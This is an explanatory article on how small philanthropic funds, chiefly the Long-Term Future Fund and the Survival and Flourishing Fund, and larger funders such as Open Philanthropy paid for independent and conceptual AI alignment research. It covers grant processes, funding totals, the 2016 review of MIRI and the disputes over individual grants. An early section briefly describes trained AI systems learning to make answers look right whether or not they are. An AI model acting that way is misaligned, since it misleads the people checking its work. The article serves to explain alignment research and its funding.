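# Small-grant funders and independent or conceptual AI alignment research

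## Who are these funders, and whom do they pay?

Since 2017 a few philanthropic funds have paid people outside universities and AI companies to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. The main ones are the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made mostly small grants until it closed in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor and co-founder of Skype. Some of the money has gone to theorists working alone. People in the field often say this is because larger funders, especially Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), passed over such work.

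### Alignment research, with and without experiments

Developers shape a modern AI system's behavior mostly by training it, rewarding some outputs over others, rather than by programming it line by line. The system can end up pursuing something they didn't intend. For example, if people reward answers that look right, the system may learn to make its answers look right whether or not they are. Alignment researchers try to prevent this or at least detect it, which gets harder as AI systems' answers draw on more knowledge than the people checking them have.

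Much of the field works by experiment, in which researchers build a task, train a system on it and measure what happens. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues describe one example in *July 2021*, a report on a batch of LTFF grants. The fund gave $150,000 to Nick Hay, who had a doctorate in machine learning, to build simulated worlds in which an AI system has to fit in with a group of agents already there. The system must work out what role each agent plays and take up one of those roles. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, liked it because "fitting in" is hard to define, so a system would probably have to learn it from feedback in some complicated way.

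Conceptual research proceeds mainly by argument, definition and mathematics. The same batch included $35,000 for Joe Collman, who was studying ways for people to supervise AI systems with the help of other AI systems. In one such scheme, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. Collman had found a new problem with debate and had proposed a variant that splits a debater into separate agents. One of them is put behind a "veil of ignorance", so that it has to choose without knowing some fact about its own position. He argued that the debaters would then settle into better patterns of play. None of this required training a model, which left the funder with little to inspect. Adam Gleave, who evaluated the grant, found the idea promising but had no detailed write-up to check it against.

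In agent foundations, a branch of conceptual research, researchers look for mathematical accounts of agents, goals and reasoning. A typical question is what it would mean for a program to reason well about a world that contains the program. This work can go on for years before it applies to any existing AI system, if it ever does.

Collman was an independent researcher, someone who does research on a grant without an employer or a university post. The LTFF often described such grants as a number of months' salary. Hay, by contrast, was to be a visiting scholar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, advised by Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch. Critch had also co-founded SFF, and such overlaps are common in a field this small.

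### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF began in 2017 as one of several donor-supported funds within EA Funds, a grantmaking program of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Anyone could donate to the fund or apply for a grant. Its fund managers evaluated and voted on applications, mostly part-time alongside other work in the field.

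Over its life the LTFF made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, by EA Funds' count, or about $43,000 each on average. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or giving money in the field, gives the usual range as $5,000 to $200,000, though some grants were smaller. In the July 2021 batch, which totaled $982,469 for 18 grantees, one person got $1,571 to attend a two-week summer school on science diplomacy.

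Most of that batch had nothing to do with alignment theory. The largest grants Bergal and colleagues describe were $200,000 for a forecasting tournament on existential risks and $177,000 to set up the Centre for the Governance of AI as an independent nonprofit. Others paid for a master's degree and for a book on the history of longtermism, the view that the far future matters a great deal morally. The fund covered the long-run future in general and became mostly a fund for AI risk only in its last years. So the $35 million is an upper limit on what the LTFF gave to alignment research of any kind, and theorists received far less.

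SFF was one of the LTFF's donors. Bergal and colleagues report $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF in 2021, and SFF's grant list shows two more payments, $1,417,000 later that year and $692,000 in 2023. Together they come to about $2.8 million, or 8% of everything the LTFF ever granted, so adding the two funds' totals counts some of Tallinn's money twice. Asya Bergal, the LTFF's chair in 2021, also worked at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, and warned readers not to take an LTFF grant as a sign of what Open Philanthropy would do.

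### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organizes their evaluation, and donors then pay for the grants it recommends. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. Tallinn has since paid for most of the grants directly. Other donors have joined particular rounds, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. SFF chooses grants using a method called the S-Process, in which several evaluators state how much they value each extra dollar to each applicant, and software calculates the grant amounts from those values.

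The yearly totals below are based on the round totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The figures for the first round of 2019, all of 2025, and the Initiative Committee, which chooses recipients without taking applications, are instead sums from the fund's grant list.

| Year | Total ($ million) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.9 | Two rounds |
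| 2020 | 5.4 | Two rounds |
| 2021 | 19.4 | Two rounds |
| 2022 | 18.1 | Two rounds |
| 2023 | 32.7 | Two rounds, without $9.6 million that a separate program, Lightspeed Grants, organized |
| 2024 | 40.6 | Main round (19.9), a round for AI hardware controls (4.1), Initiative Committee (16.6) |
| 2025 | 34.3 | One round, including about $9.4 million in pledges to match other donors' gifts |

The sum, about $153 million, covers everything SFF supported, including biosecurity, AI policy, journalism and longevity research, so by itself it too is a poor measure of funding for alignment theory.

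SFF mostly funds organizations with staff and budgets, unlike the LTFF, which writes small checks to individuals. SFF is smaller than Coefficient Giving, but in 2025 it recommended about as much money as the LTFF granted in its entire existence. The *Bulletin* counts 89 SFF grants that year, averaging about $390,000, roughly nine times the LTFF's average. Eight were for $1 million or more, including matching pledges. In 2023 the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities received $3,247,000, and in 2024 the Initiative Committee gave $4 million to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

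### How a grant reaches one person

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supports individuals, but nearly always through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers a grant for a person or project without charitable status. Under its 2026 rules, SFF cannot recommend money for an independent researcher who lacks a sponsor, and the researcher must have the sponsorship agreement in place before applying. In 2025, for example, it recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by David Lorell, both through Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion forum LessWrong. It also recommended $202,000 for research led by James Payor through the Good Forever Foundation. Each recommendation was five or six times the size of an average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

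There are exceptions. In 2024 the Initiative Committee made an unconditional gift of $200,000 to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and added $16,000 to a scholarship for Haydn Belfield, who studies AI governance. SFF lists the two men themselves as the recipients. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Survival and Flourishing*, a sister organization, Survival and Flourishing Projects, also made smaller grants to individuals, while SFF generally funded existing charities.

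The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid people directly. A researcher could apply without an introduction, an institution or a sponsor. Not needing a sponsor mattered for newcomers, because a charity has to know and trust someone before it agrees to sponsor them. The charity that housed the fund handled the legal work of paying individuals for research. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's departing head lists grants to individuals among the kinds that were legally complex for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

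### From 2017 to 2026

When the LTFF began making grants in 2017, few other funders were active in AI safety. SFF followed in the third quarter of 2019 with six grants totaling $880,000, all to organizations or their projects. Money then became plentiful. SFF's total more than tripled between 2020 and 2021, and in February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million within the year. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and many grantees lost money they had been counting on. Applicants turned to the remaining funders, and during 2023 the LTFF appealed publicly for donations because it had more good applications than money. Tallinn's giving did not shrink, and SFF's first round of 2023 distributed $21 million, more than twice the estimated $10 million.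 The shortage was worst for people who depended on the LTFF or had expected FTX money, many of them individuals who could not easily apply to SFF. By 2026 far more money was available, and the LTFF's managers closed the fund, partly because other grantmakers had set up large programs and partly because the managers wanted to do other things.

### The scale of Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it also directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving spent $168 million on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025,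 and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, ten times what the LTFF granted in its lifetime and more than twice SFF's total for 2019 to 2025.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts Coefficient's 2025 grants more broadly, at about $400 million across 226 grants, which would make the average about $1.8 million. An organization that makes grants of that size has a practical reason to leave a $35,000 application to another funder, whatever it thinks of theoretical work.

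The boundary between the large funder and the small ones has also become less clear. In 2026 Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, joined Tallinn as a second funder of SFF's main round, which came to $63.64 million, compared with an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Most of the money for several theory grants in that round comes from Moskovitz. The Eisenstat Research Program, a theory project sponsored by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is to receive $65,000 from Tallinn and $435,000 from Moskovitz. Payor's research is to receive $9,000 from Tallinn and $198,000 from Moskovitz. Moskovitz is funding this work on the advice of SFF's evaluators, not through Coefficient's own staff.

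## Which work did larger funders pass over, and why?

A large funder can turn down alignment theory for at least four reasons: it may think the work is unpromising, it may be unable to judge the work's quality, the recipient may carry reputational or legal risk, or the grant may be too small to justify the staff time. A theorist can answer doubts about quality with better papers, but those won't reduce the staff time needed to process a small grant. The best-documented case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the main questions were whether the research was promising and who could judge that.

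### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years it mainly wrote and spoke about the problems of AI safety. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, mostly in agent foundations. By 2016 its budget was about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy published a long account of how it reached its decision because so many people had found MIRI's work hard to assess.

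MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months and, at the funder's request, favored work by newer staff. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, a program might have to bet on a distant digit of pi without time to calculate it. The fifth was about how a system can reason reliably about computations similar or identical to its own.

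Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safer AI. The advisers and the funder's staff then met for a full day.

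Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on reflective reasoning, which its reviewer said relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers thought the results as a whole were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and that a supervised student would have done substantially better. They also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risks. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems.

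Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, a third of the yearly amount it had considered. It thought it could have justified any amount from zero to $1.5 million, and it chose the one that best signaled its attitude. Even so, MIRI (2016) described the grant as the largest it had received to date.

Some of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI at all had little to do with the five results. MIRI had written in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when few others did, and its senior staff had put a lot of time into the review. Although Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced by the research, it also argued that support would be especially valuable if the work was better than it looked, because traditional sources were unlikely to fund it.

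### Disagreement, or difficulty in judging?

Open Philanthropy didn't fully trust its verdict because it could find few people clearly qualified to judge MIRI's research. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence about the research. But MIRI could have said the same about any poor review, so its prediction gave funders no reason to think the research was good. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others. He had also collaborated with MIRI, so he may have shared more of its assumptions.

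Later events suggest that the difficulty of judging the work played a large part. One of the five results, logical induction, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. It received no outside review in 2016 because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. In 2017, a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy calls outstanding but does not name reviewed it very favorably.

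In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* gives that review as one of two main reasons for the increase. The other was that the funder had since made several more AI safety grants, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical on balance, but now saw a better case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

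One enthusiastic reviewer helped raise MIRI's support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. A funder would probably not search as hard for the right reviewer to assess a theorist working alone on a $40,000 grant.

In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI called the award by far the largest contribution it had ever received. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and it usually preferred not to provide more than half of any organization's funding. In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years. Three of its grants to MIRI, including these two, came to $6.9 million, about a fifth of all the money the LTFF gave in its lifetime. Not all of Open Philanthropy's money paid for theory, since MIRI also had a machine learning agenda and ran workshops and internships. Even so, the largest funder does not seem to have ignored the best-known organization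 in agent foundations, which SFF also still supported in 2025.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal

In June 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures said that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also said it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff.

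Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the announcement on the EA Forum as *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). It didn't list the areas, but readers there compiled a partial list: the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, the moral status of digital minds, and gene editing. None of these is alignment research, though some people study digital minds because they think the subject bears on AI risk.

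The clearest loss for alignment was at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much conceptual research first appears. Oliver Habryka, who leads it, wrote in the discussion that Lightcone "obviously works on AI Safety" but apparently not in a way that Open Philanthropy could now support. In his November 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, he reported that Lightcone needed about $3 million for the next year and had about $200,000 in the bank. He wrote that its past funders considered it cost-effective, but that most could no longer fund it or expected to give less, for largely unrelated reasons.

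Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes the appeal's more specific explanation, in which Habryka says Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for projects involved in almost any amount of "rationality community building", even if that was a small part of their work. The rationality community is a loose network, centered on LessWrong, of people who try to improve their own reasoning, and many of them work on AI risk. Theorists depended on Lightcone for a place to publish, and some for fiscal sponsorship, so Open Philanthropy's withdrawal could hurt them even if no theorist lost a grant.

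Habryka also said that Open Philanthropy had turned Lightcone down about 14 months before the announcement. After six months of delays, its staff told him that they would fund only LessWrong, and not his work on software for SFF and for Lightspeed Grants, a grant program he had designed to bring in donors besides Tallinn. He had the impression that they thought both were a waste of time and money. Another commenter thought the refusal was natural, since Tallinn already wanted to make large donations and could pay for the tools himself. In both accounts, the disputed funding was for grantmaking infrastructure, not research.

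### Risk and responsibility

Habryka described the new policy as closer to a blacklist than a narrowing of priorities. He objected that the funder had ruled out particular "methods, associations or conclusions" in advance instead of judging each project by its effect on AI risk.

Moskovitz replied in the same discussion. He agreed that the policy was broad and said this was deliberate. He said he couldn't know every grantee, had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust either the community's or Open Philanthropy's judgment by default, and felt responsible for what his money supported. The policy cut areas where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble. He accepted that this might leave valuable work unfunded and hoped that other donors would support it.

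Moskovitz repeatedly asked people not to reduce his reasons to public relations. He wrote that attention, energy, capacity for stress and political influence were more limited than money. For example, he said people in San Francisco still blamed him for supporting the district attorney Chesa Boudin. The only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that supported Boudin in later years. He doubted that delegation would help, because critics would blame him anyway. His team had told him this when he proposed endowing a separate body to fund unusual projects, and he thought they were right.

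In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a 2025 podcast episode, Habryka argued that a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. A commenter thought Habryka had mistaken a moral objection for a concern about reputation. Moskovitz had written that he no longer wanted to discover he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed, which partly supports the commenter's reading. Neither the moral objection nor the concern about reputation depends on whether a particular line of alignment theory is promising.

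Berger acknowledged that he and his staff would be somewhat more constrained than before, though how much more is disputed. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes* estimated that Good Ventures still accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Lukeprog, who works on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, denied this, particularly for his own team. Other donors were becoming more important, and Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes supporting them as a major change of direction. Staff could now at least show another donor a project that Good Ventures had refused.

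In October 2025 an update to Berger's post reported that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-center AI policy and a few smaller areas. The update didn't mention rationality community building.

Habryka was still critical in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of the grantmaking platform Manifund. He said that Coefficient Giving now directs much of its money toward protecting its funders' reputations and rarely publishes reasoning that outsiders can check. He had an interest in making this criticism, since he was planning a rival way for donors to give. But his complaint about published reasoning matters for explaining refusals. The 2016 account of MIRI sets out the funder's doubts in detail, and without something similar for later decisions, an applicant can only guess at the reasons.

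Legal risk is a separate matter, and the evidence for it comes mainly from the small funders. It contributed to the LTFF's closure.

### The cost of a small grant

The MIRI review also suggests how expensive careful evaluation is. If Dewey's time was worth $100 an hour, his 100 hours alone cost $10,000. That is 2% of a $500,000 grant but nearly a quarter of the LTFF's average grant of about $43,000. A sensible funder would check a small application less thoroughly, or rely on someone who already knew the applicant and the subject. But an outsider learns very little from a quick check of theoretical work, so small grant size is a bigger obstacle for theory than for work that is easier to judge.

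The number of grants required is another obstacle to larger funders making small ones. Coefficient Giving distributed its 2025 AI safety funding through 226 grants. At the LTFF's average grant size, it would have needed more than 9,000.

Still, small size did not always rule out funding. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about AI risk, with $100,000 over two years. According to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which reproduces the funder's description, it also gave MIRI $150,000 for a retraining program. MIRI spent that money on stipends and guidance for programmers and other technical people considering a move into AI risk work. Both grants went through MIRI. For the retraining program, this let Open Philanthropy support individuals without evaluating each one, but unlike the LTFF's open applications,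 it only worked for people MIRI knew or was willing to assess.

Large funders may also deliberately leave some projects to others. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by one of SFF's recommenders (the people who evaluate its applications), mentions that Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to skip the organizations it fully funds and support good projects that it doesn't. In those cases, the lack of a grant from Good Ventures is little evidence of what it thinks of the work.

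### Theory that larger funders paid for

Like MIRI, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded to do theoretical work on alignment, had a large backer. Open Philanthropy had funded it, and in late 2024 lukeprog wrote that the funder would do so again, depending on how much more money the center could use. Another participant in that exchange recalled that the center itself had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest. Habryka listed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith among the people and organizations that Open Philanthropy had supported to great effect.

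Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical AI safety proposals was mainly for experiments on language models, but it also invited conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and theoretical work on inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training toward one solution when several would fit the data. This work is closer to current machine learning than most of agent foundations is, which fits the advisers' view in 2016 that safety research works best in close contact with machine learning. The UK government's Alignment Project now funds theory too.

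Larger funders did not pass over alignment theory as a whole. In 2016 Open Philanthropy declined to fund rapid growth in agent foundations because it doubted the work, but a year later it more than doubled its annual support. In 2024 Good Ventures refused to fund rationality community building, including at an organization that many theorists relied on, but its stated reasons were about responsibility and limited attention. For independent researchers asking for tens of thousands of dollars, the most likely explanation is that their applications were too small to be worth processing. This is an inference from the size of Coefficient Giving's grants and the effort needed to evaluate theory, and it leaves open whether the staff would have liked the research if they had looked at it.

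## How did the Long-Term Future Fund decide on a grant?

Many applications to the LTFF were for less than $50,000, too little to justify a review as thorough as Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI. Instead, one manager took charge of each application and often relied on what trusted colleagues knew about the applicant. This let the fund support theorists with almost no academic record in alignment, but it also led to many of the complaints about the fund.

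### From application to payment

Managers first did a quick check and rejected applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak. Between May 2023 and March 2024 they rejected 153 of 825 applications (19%) at this stage, judging by figures in Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' report on that period.

Each remaining application went to a lead manager, whom the fund called the principal investigator. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023), the lead manager assessed the application's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above a threshold, which was 2.9 at the time.

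Managers mainly used the scores to express how likely an application was to deserve funding. They didn't try to track how much good each dollar would do, so a score of 4 didn't mean twice as much good per dollar as a score of 2. They also took less care over the exact score when an application was clearly above or below the threshold.

Some fund managers made explicit estimates. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on 27 grants, Adam Gleave considered giving doctoral students an extra $20,000 a year. He thought this would buy 2 to 8 more hours of productive work a week, at $50 to $200 an hour. For a typical junior AI safety researcher, he would be very excited to pay $50 an hour and would lean against paying $200. But he added that the amount he would pay could be four times higher or lower depending on the person, so the result still depended mostly on his opinion of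 the applicant.

Averaging the scores allowed one enthusiastic manager to outweigh several lukewarm ones. Scores of 5, 2 and 2, for example, average 3, which passes a threshold of 2.9. Zhang and colleagues say the fund generally leaned toward a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, because they thought this was a better way to find big successes than looking for grants that everyone mildly liked. In one case, the lead manager strongly supported $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people entering the field. Two others examined the application in detail and were not convinced, but the managers voted and the grant passed.

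According to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the fund's managers changed their voting method partway through that round. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, explained that the first method favored grants that everyone thought were vaguely good. Under the new method, each manager proposed how to spend 15% of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed a grant. Each also proposed uses for a further 45%, and the group added these proposals together until the money ran out. The change made little difference, adding one grant and removing another.

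By 2023, there was often little discussion of applications. Asya Bergal, the departing chair, reports in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* (2023) that most applications were looked at by only one manager, with Bergal as a second reader. She thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

The workload explains much of this. Ozzie Gooen, a temporary manager in 2021, thought a typical $20,000 project might take 10 hours to evaluate properly. But the fund received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023), a manager estimated that the fund had the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff. Assuming 2,000 hours in a full-time year, that leaves less than three and a half hours per application.

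Grants went through legal checks after approval. In 2019 the managers only recommended grants, and the Centre for Effective Altruism checked that each one was practical and fitted its charitable purposes. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes similar checks at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a sister fund with some of the same managers. Reviewers who know charity law look at each grant approved there, and almost all grants pass.

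Legal limits could still affect who paid. *Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2022), a report on the second half of 2021, describes a $50,000 grant to John Wentworth for six months of general alignment research. The fund's managers liked the proposal but worried that work this open-ended might go beyond what a charity could fund, so they recommended it to a private donor.

### How managers judged three theorists

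Adam Shimi finished a doctorate in 2020 on the theory of distributed computing, which studies how separate computers work together, and wanted to move into alignment. In the round that the May 2021 report covers, the LTFF gave him $60,000 for a year of independent research. He planned to formalize goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Gleave, who wrote up the grant, doubted anyone would find a definition that everyone accepted, but he thought trying would expose hidden assumptions and reduce confusion in the field.

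Shimi's academic record didn't help Gleave much. Other researchers had cited Shimi's earlier work only six times. He had published at respectable conferences, but Gleave didn't know the subject well enough to judge the papers. Gleave relied mainly on Shimi's writing about AI, especially a literature review on goal-directedness that Shimi had posted on the AI Alignment Forum.

Gleave normally set a high bar for long periods of independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive alone. He was more positive about Shimi, who had already completed a doctorate and was being mentored for about an hour a week by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI. The grant was also partly a way to support Shimi until he found a long-term job, which the pandemic had made harder.

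The fund relied even more on other people's opinions for Alex Turner's first grant, in April 2019. Turner was a third-year doctoral student in computer science who supported himself by teaching and wanted more time to work on alignment. He was studying impact measures, which are ways to define how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that designers can limit the change. With a good measure, a system told to make paperclips might stop after a few thousand instead of trying to turn everything it could reach into paperclips.

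Habryka recommended the grant even though he thought impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment. He admired the way Turner worked. Turner had read and reviewed many math textbooks on LessWrong, asked for criticism early, and soon made original contributions. Habryka deferred to other alignment researchers on the value of the research. He wrote that without their endorsement he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large.

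The fund gave Turner $30,000 in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. The second grant was for research on when AI systems seek power, and Turner later proved theorems on the subject. By then Habryka was more open to impact measures, though still skeptical. Habryka did little new investigation for the third grant because he had already evaluated Turner twice. Evidence from the first grant made the later ones easier to assess.

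Wentworth was already well known to the managers when they gave him $35,000 in 2021 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is the idea that many human concepts are such natural ways to describe the world that a trained AI system would probably learn similar ones. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one scored it lower, and one didn't score it.

Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, found the project very exciting but said he would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't. He thought researchers who had done good work should have something like tenure, so that they could follow ideas that others didn't find promising. He also mentioned that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both at MIRI, were very positive about Wentworth's work.

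For all three men, forum posts and the opinions of other alignment researchers largely took the place of journal articles and academic references. Those researchers could judge whether a piece of theory was original and competent, but they were less reliable on whether the whole approach was worth funding, because many of them had chosen to work on similar problems. Open Philanthropy had faced the same difficulty with MIRI in 2016.

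Managers sometimes funded people with hardly any track record. Marc-Everin Carauleanu was almost unknown to them when he asked for $2,491 to write about how altruism evolved in humans and what that might mean for alignment. Hubinger liked the idea, talked with him and thought he deserved a chance. The small sum also made the grant a little easier to approve.

Conversation counted for even more in three of the 2019 grants to independent researchers. Alex Zhu, then a manager, justified all three in nearly the same words, saying that the research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety every time he talked with the applicant. Researchers at MIRI were to assess the results. Habryka trusted formal interviews less, because applicants are trying to seem competent. He thought he learned much more by working on a problem with someone for a few hours, but most strangers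 had no chance to do that with a grantmaker.

These early write-ups are the best public evidence of how the managers thought, but later decisions may have been based on less reasoning. By late 2021 the managers were writing less about each grant because they had more grants to handle. Bergal later stopped requiring detailed reports because she thought making more good grants mattered more than explaining each one.

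### How the bar moved

The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and had reached 2.9 by August 2023. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first increase to a fall in the money available for the field, and the later ones to the LTFF's own shortage of cash. They say the threshold peaked around September 2023 and had returned to about its early 2023 level by the time of their 2024 report.

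The table shows acceptance rates over a longer period, combining figures from the fund's reports and from Bergal. Percentages of all applications are calculated from the counts, and a dash means there is no matching figure.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Share of all applications | Share excluding desk rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | Almost 100 | 23 | About 23% | – |
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | – |
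| Second half of 2021 | – | 34 | – | 54% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | – | – | – | 50% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | – |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19% | 24% |

The fund's acceptance rate fell from 50% to 24%, making grants much harder to get than they had been a year earlier. But the rate had been even lower in 2020, so the years with high acceptance rates were the exception. In August 2023 the managers said that applications had become better as well as more numerous. If so, the fall in the acceptance rate understates how much the standard rose. The managers were asking for donations at the time, though, which gave them a reason to stress the quality of the applications they couldn't fund.

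The same appeal included examples of what the fund would pay for at different budgets. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, ranked six months of applications by average score and grouped them by how much money the fund would need to reach them on the list. Parikh and Linch Zhang picked some at random from each group, and Zhang altered and combined them into fictional cases.

One of the strongest cases was a $55,000 grant for a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science, who would spend a year looking for new ways advanced AI models fail. The managers might have funded this even if they had only $100,000 to give out over six months.

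A much lower-scoring application was for $85,000 to help a computer science graduate move into agent foundations. The LTFF had already paid this person to learn about machine learning safety, without substantial results. The application would have passed the threshold of 2.0 but not the later, higher ones. The low score is weak evidence that managers disliked agent foundations, because the disappointing earlier grant alone could explain it.

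Zhang also described a typical applicant near the funding threshold. A student or recent graduate of a prestigious university wants 6 to 12 months of support for a project that a well-known mentor likes but the managers don't. The applicant shows signs of ability and commitment, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought a typical application like this was just above the threshold of 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. The applicant could probably have got a grant in early 2022, but the same application would probably have failed a year later.

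In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more fictionalized cases, with requests ranging from $6,000 to $175,000, based on applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected. It didn't say which it had accepted. Several of the applicants had strong records. One, who had published in major machine learning venues, wanted $60,000 for six months of research on deception in language models. Another case was a $65,000 request for a benchmark of goal-directed behavior in language models, an experimental approach to the concept that Shimi had set out to formalize. None of the nine was in agent foundations. Nine cases are too few to show how theorists fared, but they suggest that by then even an applicant with a good publication record might be only a borderline candidate.

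### The dispute over the April 2019 grants

The April 2019 round distributed $923,150 through 23 grants. Habryka explained his recommendations in far more detail than donors were used to. Many readers thanked him, but the detail also gave them more to criticize. One commenter, who had at least skimmed more than 180 comments, counted four grants totaling $138,000 that several people had questioned because the benefits were too uncertain.

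One disputed grant was $28,000 for printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that teaches scientific reasoning. A Russian effective altruism group planned to give the books as prizes to about 650 participants in two international math competitions. Habryka argued that the participants were unusually able and still young enough to change direction, and that an engaging book could improve their thinking. He admitted he knew little about the team.

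A critic replied that this fell well short of the evidence that effective altruists claim to demand. The critic argued that a book about effective altruism would be cheaper than a $43 novel and more relevant for recruiting people, and that winners of math competitions needed lessons in reasoning less than almost anyone. Other readers thought the grant could damage the movement's reputation. Habryka answered that the organizers had read the book and liked it, and that the gifts would have no significant link to effective altruism. He thought that, at worst, some people would dislike the book. His reply reasonably addressed the worry about harm but did less to show that the books would help, since his view of their effects came mostly from his own observations.

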